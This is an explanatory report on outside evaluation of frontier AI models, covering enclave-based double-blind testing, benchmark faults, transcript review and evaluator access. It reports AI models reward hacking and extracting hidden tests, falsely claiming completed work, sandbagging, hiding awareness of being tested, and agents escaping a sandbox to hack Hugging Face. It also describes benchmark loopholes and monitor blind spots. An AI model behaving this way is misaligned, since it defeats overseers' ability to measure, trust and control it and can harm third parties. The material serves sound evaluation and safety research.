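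Both sides must still trust the chip maker, because the lowest layers of software are closed. Enclaves have also had security flaws, including some that allowed side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing.

If both sides can read all the code, these checks are enough. Two millionaires could find out who is richer by sending their bank balances to an enclave whose program outputs the answer and deletes everything. AI tests are harder because the code may be secret too. The developer doesn't want to reveal how it runs its model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades.

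Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list, which includes adding and multiplying tables of numbers but excludes anything that uses the network. The evaluator can then approve code without reading all of it. For the evaluator's hidden code, the list must also exclude operations that could expose the model, because the evaluator may receive the output.

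A full test with PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, goes as follows:

1. The two sides agree to run a test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. That side can also switch it off, but has no other special power.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed list of hashes and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to develop against.
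4. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it or refuses. The enclave runs nothing without both approvals.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

When the two sides approve the code, they also decide what information may leave the system. Nobody inspects the results before they are released, so a mistake in the code review could release something neither side meant to share.

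### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried the method across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions, so neither side risked a secret.

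Creating and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a running time of under two hours, perhaps because it counts different stages. A five-row test is too small to predict the running time of a real one, so the trial's more useful finding is that people spent far longer agreeing on the computation than the computer spent doing it.

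The trial also left out one of the hardest parts, since the evaluator could see the model's full architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but it would for a commercial model.

### The pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced two tests in which both sides used real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded AVERI, according to Fortune (2026).

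AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and MLCommons has published 1,200 of them as a demonstration. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute wrote its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

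| | The evaluator | Google DeepMind | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | No | No |
| The model's responses | Yes | No | No |
| Model weights | No | Yes | No |
| Results | Yes | A confidential report from AVERI | No |

The table follows the participants' own description. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. A diagram in the technical report shows only total scores going to the evaluator, but according to the text, AVERI decrypted the individual outputs and its staff graded them. Having people grade individual outputs improves the test because they can notice a strange answer that an average would hide.

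Nobody has published a score for Gemini. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The technical report also omits the number of prompts. Outsiders can therefore learn that the method ran from start to finish, but they can learn nothing about how safe the model is.

An evaluator planning a similar test would also have little basis for estimating the computing, time and money needed. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing work at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip, and wasn't measured in the pilot. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but don't say how long these took. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the work, although AVERI accepts free use of models from several developers, including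 Google DeepMind.

The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also an easy case because it fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google released it for general use in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to such clusters, where the timing of messages between chips might reveal information about the model.

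### How blind was it?

In a medical trial, "double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the treatment, so their expectations can't affect the result. In the pilot, it meant that each side hid something from the other, but AVERI knew it was grading a Google model. An evaluator who also wanted blind grading could mix in answers from other models and remove the names.

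The secrecy was incomplete too. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the software that runs Gemini using only open-source components, so some of its proprietary code stayed in the enclave. AVERI could not fully inspect that code or fully check it against the approved list, and knowingly accepted this. But the list makes it safe to approve code without reading it, so AVERI had to trust Google for that part of the software.

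The enclave's operating system had a related weakness. Its source code is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, rented out the machine and helped to vouch for the software. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to read a customer's data, and that neither has much reason to. The argument is weaker when the cloud provider is also the company that isn't supposed to see the questions. The GPT-2 trial had a better design in this respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia, which checked the software, owned neither the model nor the questions. Google might not want to put Gemini's weights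 on a competitor's cloud, but it could let an independent body verify the enclave.

Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More precisely, Google could not see them unless its code or services behaved differently from how it described them to AVERI. That is still better than a promise not to log prompts. An ordinary log left on by mistake would probably disappear with the enclave, so a leak would more likely require deliberate tampering. Nothing suggests that Google tampered, but all the detailed evidence comes from participants, and half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

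### A secret test can still be a bad one

Secrecy during a test can't undo earlier exposure. If an evaluator put the Django username bug in an enclave, a model that had memorised the fix would still reproduce it. The reserve prompts avoid this problem, but a developer can practise on the 1,200 public ones, which cover the same twelve categories. That is fine if the practice makes the model safer in general, but if it mainly teaches the model to recognise AILuminate's style, the score will be too high even though no secret prompt has leaked.

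Hidden questions may also be poor questions. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. Its experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to grade, so the prompts differ from what real users type. MLCommons also warns of considerable variance from the choice of prompts and from automatic grading. AVERI's human graders may have reduced the variance from grading, but a small set of prompts would increase the variance from prompt choice.

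Secrecy makes such faults harder to find. OpenAI could read SWE-bench's hidden tests, which is how it discovered that one problem's tests required the name `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned. In the pilot, Google could not see the prompts, so it could not point to one and object that AVERI had misjudged the answer. Other researchers can't check the grades either. After each test, the evaluator could publish a random sample of prompts, answers and grades, then retire those prompts. A second evaluator could also regrade the rest in confidence. Both checks have drawbacks, but without either kind, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

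An enclave also doesn't show that customers get the same model that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has a commercial reason to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about its design. The enclave could also hash the weights it receives, but this would help only if the public service produced a matching hash that outsiders could trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove an evaluation ran on the relevant model. Until something like it exists, an evaluator can send harmless prompts to both versions and compare the answers. Large differences would be suspicious, but similar answers wouldn't prove that the models are identical. The public product may also have extra filters around the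 model.

The method also suits tests like AVERI's, whose prompts needed only written answers, much better than tests of agents that use the internet. An agent with internet access could send the questions out of the enclave, so the tester would have to put copies of the necessary websites inside, like those in WebArena. Both sides would then have more code to review.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of very capable models safer, because if a model altered its harness or sandbox, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic. They say each layer of software is hashed as it loads, so the hashing might miss a change a model made later. The pilot didn't test the idea.

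### Looking inside the model

Some evaluators want to examine a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, for example to find an ability that it has learned to hide. This is riskier for the developer, because detailed internal measurements might let someone reconstruct parts of the model.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would add two layers to an enclave. A standard interface would let evaluators take measurements inside the model without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. The proposal also compares three ways of dividing control between the parties, to encourage more developers to take part.

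| Component | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Encrypted memory and signed software lists on one server | Built, and used in the August pilot |
| Joint review and approval of code | Built, and used in the August pilot |
| Approved-list check on hidden code | Built, but did not cover all of Google's code |
| Enclaves spread over many machines, for the largest models | Planned by the pilot's team |
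| Interface for measurements inside the model | Designed |
| Controlled exit for those measurements | Designed |

The proposal calls the underlying hardware "production-ready" but says the interface for evaluators still needs to be built and tested. The August pilot mostly supports the hardware claim for a model on one chip. It provides no evidence for models spread over dozens of chips, the kind governments are most likely to want examined.

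*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same gap between the secure audit systems that are possible and those anyone has put in place. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on this gap. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft and later software to test AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards, including ways to measure how much AI helps people at work.

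The agreement covers research and doesn't require any developer to submit a model. As of early December 2026, no results from it appear to be public, and outsiders may have to wait for them. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

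## How can a score be wrong when the platform works as designed?

An evaluator can keep the questions secret, contain the agent, give every model the same budget, and still publish a misleading score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound result. Task validity means a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the scorer gives credit if and only if the system has completed the task. When either condition fails, the software usually reports no error, and the score comes out too high or too low.

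Contamination breaks the first condition, as with the memorised Django fix, but a model can also get a wrong score on a question it has never seen.

### Credit without the work

In reward hacking, a system gets credit through a shortcut, so its score is too high. METR's time horizons show how large the error can be.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do its software tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5,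 whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's estimated horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of its successes were reward hacks. The underlying success rate probably fell by a smaller proportion. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *h* is the horizon. This is a simple curve of the type METR fits. On a six-hour task, a model with a 13-hour horizon would succeed 68% of the time, and one with a six-hour horizon 50% of the time. A fairly modest number of hacked runs can therefore halve the estimated horizon.

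METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

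| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too low if the model could also have solved the tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Removes all the data for several informative long tasks |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Gives credit for the shortcuts |

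The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Under the standard rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Its horizon is more than 20 times as long under the most generous rule.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based that judgement on the long-term trend, but also had to rely on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

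METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A tester could therefore explicitly forbid the known shortcuts and repeat the runs. If the cheating stopped and the success rate stayed about the same, the model could evidently do the work. If the success rate fell sharply, the model probably could not do the work without the shortcuts.

### Tasks that nobody can pass, or anybody can

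A model can only exploit flaws that the task's designers left in. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. Some errors made scores too high, and others made them too low.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | In 38% of tasks the request is impossible, and the scorer only checks that the agent changed nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
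| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests without knowing the password that protects them | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web tasks) | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model acting as judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
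| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Live websites changed and broke 13 of the 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that understands the ticket rules and correctly declines an impossible request has earned the credit, so not every airline score is 38 points too high. The OSWorld figure of 28% comes from 13 broken tasks out of 46, so a model would lose the full 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

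Some faults give the agent access to the answer. KernelBench once failed to clear the correct results from the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. In a coding test, the project's saved history may contain the fix a person wrote. Other faults, such as a missing file or an unreliable tool, make success impossible.

OpenAI found many tasks with unfair tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. It chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the request didn't specify, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond the request. For example, one request describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the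 tests come from a fix for three bugs.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full set, so a good programmer who never guessed an unstated requirement might score no higher than about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. A contaminated model can score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included information about the release notes for the required change.

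OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, which are more common among problems that models pass. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified, where agents could pass 5.2% of the problems without producing a correct repair. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. To measure the net error, an evaluator has to audit a random sample drawn from both passes and failures.

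### Checking a benchmark before using it

Most outside evaluators use tests that someone else built. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they first write down what they want to measure, survey the public benchmarks, and then validate each candidate:

1. Record what the benchmark claims to measure and how well its construction and past use support that claim. Read some of the questions if possible.
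2. Decide whether it measures the ability directly, measures something related, or predicts a real-world outcome. An indirect measure needs supporting evidence, for example from subject experts or an analysis of how an attacker would use the ability.
3. Check that the difficulty suits the purpose. If all the leading models score near the maximum, the benchmark is "saturated" and can't separate them. A reliable human score helps readers judge whether 10% is good or bad.
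4. Check the number and variety of questions, and the risk that models have already seen them.
5. Estimate the labour and computing costs, check that the test works with different systems, and look for published results to compare with.

These steps would catch some of the problems with SWE-bench Verified, which covers only 12 projects, has public answers and is nearly saturated. They might miss the fault in SWE-Lancer, because an evaluator could read every request without noticing that an agent can overwrite the tests. The network leaves agent tests largely to other guidance, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

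That checklist covers whether the platform clears leftover data between tasks, keeps the answers out of the agent's reach and freezes the environment when the benchmark is released. It also recommends a program that carries out a known correct solution to every task. That program should score 100%, and an agent that does nothing should score zero. Running both takes few resources, and the do-nothing agent would have exposed the airline fault immediately.

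Suspiciously regular results are another clue. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In trial runs, agents always passed one type of attack, and the researchers discovered that an agent could contact the target server directly from its own network. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%. For another attack, the scorer counted a success if the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the database had never executed it. This raised measured performance by 32.5%.

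The network also warns that a preference for automatic scoring can distort what evaluators measure. They may choose tasks because a program can mark them, then treat the result as evidence about work that is harder to mark.

### When the model refuses

A model that refuses a task usually gets zero, the same as a model that tries and fails. This may be the right score for a customer, because a product that won't do the job is no help. But it is too low for someone assessing whether the model could help an attacker, because the refusal hides the model's ability.

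Suppose a model refuses 20 of 200 tasks and solves 108 of the others. Counting refusals as failures, it scores 54%, but it would have scored 64% if it had solved every task it refused. Leaving out the refusals gives 60%, which may also be misleading because models tend to refuse the requests that look most dangerous, and those may be unusually hard or unusually easy.

OpenAI wants evaluators to report whether refusals occurred and how many attempts they affected. Its playbook gives measured examples of reward hacking and sandbagging but not of refusals, so it doesn't show how large the error from refusals typically is. Testers can search the answers for common refusal phrases, but this won't catch deliberately vague or incomplete answers. The network says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and recommends looking for them in the logs.

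A more direct solution is to test a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. Experts at SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, also used a railfree variant to examine answers to questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Running both versions on the same tasks would show how much the safeguards lower the score. However, the developer has to supply the version without safeguards, and the result describes a system that ordinary users can't get.

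### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can push results in either direction. A model that expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and so look less capable than it is. In a test of honesty or obedience, a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, so the result understates the risk.

In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged in experiments, deliberately underperforming to avoid having capabilities removed so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. Apollo also found that goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so the finding doesn't show how often the model would sandbag in ordinary tests.

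Apollo later ran similar tests on a near-final version of GPT-5.5. The tests indicated to the model that high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It also scored 100% on two other sets of questions, with and without the incentive. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this type.

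But in 52% of the samples with the incentive, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of matching samples without the incentive. Some of the reasoning included the phrase "sandbagging/deception eval" to describe the test. The incentive meant to tempt the model seems to have revealed the test's purpose.

GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly only because it detected that Apollo was testing it for dishonesty. Just 0.4% of its answers were wrong. Even if all of these came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model answered more than 99% of those samples correctly. Awareness that it put into words therefore can't explain the whole result, though unstated awareness still could.

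The test is good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag on these questions under this incentive. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a situation that looks real to it, or when tested on a dangerous ability that it might have stronger reasons to hide. Awareness of being tested also doesn't prove bad intent, since a model can notice that a question is artificial and still answer it honestly.

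A model's awareness that it is being tested can be strong enough to make the test unusable. Ivanov points out on the forum LessWrong that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives this awareness as a reason why Apollo couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

A model that shows less awareness of being tested doesn't necessarily have a better result. Apollo Research (2026) explains that evaluators detect this awareness mainly by reading a model's reasoning, when the developer gives them access, and that more capable models are likely to be better at concealing their awareness. When GPT-5.6 Sol showed less awareness in its reasoning, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware or that its awareness might be less visible. Forkast, a news site, concluded that the model had learned not to express its awareness, based partly on its more frequent reasoning about how the test would grade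 it. The evidence doesn't establish this, since a model can think about grading without realising that it is in a safety test. OpenAI's alignment researchers encountered this ambiguity in training experiments, where some models reasoned so elaborately about what the graders wanted that the researchers struggled to say whether the models believed they were being tested.

For similar reasons, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection.

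### Who checks the transcripts?

Hacked successes, broken tasks, refusals and signs of test awareness often look like ordinary passes and failures in the final score, so evaluators have to read the transcripts to tell them apart. They can't rely on the agent's own account. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

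A full METR time-horizon test produces about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacks, and then several people check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the runs' scores. METR also checks whether the model ran out of tokens. The whole test usually takes at least one to two weeks.

As with Docent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, checking only the flagged transcripts doesn't reveal what a scanner missed. Suppose an agent cheated in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a scanner catches 40 of these and wrongly flags 38 honest runs. Reviewers who read the 78 flagged transcripts can clear the 38, but the ten missed cheating runs still count as successes. If the reviewers also read 100 unflagged transcripts chosen at random, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the ten. To measure a scanner's misses precisely, evaluators may have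 to read several hundred transcripts that look normal.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro illustrates these limits, although it checked tasks as well as transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too lenient. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither shows how many faults the filter missed among the other 445.

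Model judges can fail in simpler ways, as WebArena's did when it accepted an empty reply. An agent's output may also contain text that misleads the judge, so the checklist by Zhu and colleagues requires judges that can resist such text. The international network advises evaluators to compare a scanner's labels with human labels on a representative sample, and suggests combining several scanners. Combining them helps less if they are similar models that make the same mistakes.

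Evaluators also have to choose which transcripts to read. A team that looks for cheating only in successful runs can lower a score but never raise it. The network recommends reading failed runs as well, because they may reveal refusals, formatting errors and misunderstood instructions. A team that reads both is less likely to correct only the errors that favour one conclusion.

### From a clean score to a claim about real use

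Suppose an airline tests an agent that can change bookings. The agent works in a realistic copy of the booking system, with software playing the customers, and completes 90% of the tasks. Reviewers find no hacking or broken tasks, and the records are excellent. The airline wants to claim that the agent is safe to use with real customers.

Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, the lowest grade among the necessary evidence caps this claim:

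*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every *d* in Rel(*D*).

Here *D* is the claim, Rel(*D*) is the set of evidence types whose failure would each defeat it, and *e*(*d*) is the grade for one type, from absent to strong. If there is too little information to give a grade, the rule treats it as absent. The airline's evidence might look like this:

| Necessary evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
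| Records of the agent's actions | Strong | Complete transcripts and database states |
| Repeatability | Strong | Fixed versions, and a second team got the same results |
| Limits on the agent's powers | Moderate | The refund limit worked in the copy, but nobody has tested it in the live system |
| Resistance to manipulation | Weak | Testers tried only a few simple tricks |
| Match between test and real use | Weak | No real customer has used the agent |

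The claim can be graded no higher than weak. Another 10,000 simulated bookings wouldn't change that, because they would mostly add to evidence that is already strong. A supervised trial with real customers would improve the last row, but the limit would stay at weak until the airline also tested the agent against serious attempts at manipulation.

The airline could instead claim only that the agent completed 90% of these tasks in this copy with these simulated customers. Because this claim doesn't cover real customers, the last row no longer applies, and good records may be enough to support it. The airline could also redesign the system so that the agent can only propose changes and a separate program enforces the rules. The safety claim would then depend less on the agent's judgement and more on evidence that the program works and that the agent can't bypass it.

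The main objection to the rule is that people decide the grades. Singh and colleagues assigned theirs using written criteria, and they chose words over numbers because numbers would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The criteria still leave room for disagreement. In their example of a self-driving car tested only in simulation, they grade the evidence that results carry over to real roads as weak, although they describe the comparison with field data as absent. A stricter reader could grade that evidence as absent, and the rule would then lower the whole claim to absent.

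Taking the minimum also makes the result sensitive to one harsh grade. Suppose that five types of evidence all deserve "moderate", and a reviewer has a 10% chance of grading each one too low. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will lower the limit for the whole claim. Lenient mistakes matter less, because the reviewer would have to overrate all five to raise the limit. The rule tends to err towards caution, which is reasonable for an agent that can spend customers' money but could needlessly delay a harmless product.

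Choosing which evidence is necessary may matter even more than grading it. If the airline left out resistance to manipulation, one trial with real customers could be enough to lift the limit. Singh and colleagues require evaluators to derive the list from the possible hazards and the relevant standards, and forbid them to remove an item because its grade is inconvenient. This still takes judgement, but critics can see in the table which judgement to dispute. Two reviewers could also agree on the list before the test and grade the evidence separately. If they disagreed about the weakest item, the airline would know which evidence to improve before letting the agent handle real bookings.

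## What must outside evaluators be able to see and say?

An evaluator can correct a score for cheating, refusals or test awareness only if the developer lets them see the evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to a model and information about it, and days rather than weeks to test it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while METR's time-horizon test alone usually takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find, or the public learns only what the developer chooses to reveal.

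### Three levels of access

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining a type of access to the model with an amount of information about it.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each possible next token. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Developers can also share the training data, their own test results and details of the safeguards.

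| Level | What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Does the model help with these hacking tasks? | How likely is a harmful answer that never appeared in the test? |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | How likely is that particular answer? | Could an attacker bring out a hidden ability by training the model further? |
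| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Does further training bring out the ability? | Do the company's staff respond when one of its own agents misbehaves? |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, though a popular product might produce it every day. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear. But they have to know which answer to look for, and a model can word the same answer in many ways.

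Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They believe the levels match three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. A developer could dispute that reading and argue that it owes an evaluator less.

Some evaluators get no access before release and have to test the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too few results for a reliable estimate. By the time these evaluators find a dangerous ability, the public already has access to it.

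### Reasoning, safeguards, checkpoints and further training

Even at the lowest level of access, a developer can share the model's written reasoning, which helps an evaluator tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) from a real lack of ability. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the scores showed no sign of sandbagging, and only the reasoning showed how often the model recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from such reasoning. It also warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text.

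Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers often train the model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Suppose a model helps with 2% of harmful requests as released, 30% with the filters off, and 80% in a version that also doesn't refuse. An attacker who found a way around the filters would succeed 30% of the time, which a test of the released version wouldn't reveal. But a dishonest evaluator could use the unprotected version for a real cyberattack.

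Testing earlier checkpoints lets outside evaluators see when a behaviour appeared. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader will reward over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Testing only the final checkpoint could have revealed this preference, but not that training was strengthening it. A developer who learns this during training can still change the training.

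Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can reveal an ability that prompts don't bring out. It also imitates what someone could do with stolen or openly published weights. Suppose a model fails 100 hacking tasks, and the evaluator then trains it on solutions to 20 of them. If it can now solve half of the other 80, it probably already had most of the necessary ability, since 20 examples are not many to learn from. If the evaluator had trained it on thousands of examples, they would struggle to tell whether the training had revealed the ability or taught it.

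Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Looking at the model's internals may help, but the evaluator still has to show that a pattern in the activations means what they think it means.

Deeper access is riskier for the developer. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who studies the filters learns how to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks with temporary accounts, records of every file an evaluator opens, and interfaces or enclaves that keep the weights hidden.

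### The case for working inside the company

Even with complete access to a model, outside evaluators can't see whether the company's staff respond to an alarm. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during internal testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

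Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a model internally long before its public release, and a misaligned model could do harm in that period, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent.

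Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the company with access equivalent to an employee's, because testing a finished model can't prevent harm that happened before it was finished. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. They could in theory work remotely, but on site they can more easily talk to staff and follow up on unexpected findings. The company can also protect its secrets better on its own premises, which may make it willing to show more.

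In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that an outsider can find faults the company's own staff have missed. But it is weak evidence of how many remain, because one person examined only part of the monitoring.

In July and August 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

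Charnock and colleagues recommend that regular assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. They want the work to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. If evaluators visited only once, a team could switch off a monitor the following month without their knowing.

### Secrecy, cost and dependence on the host

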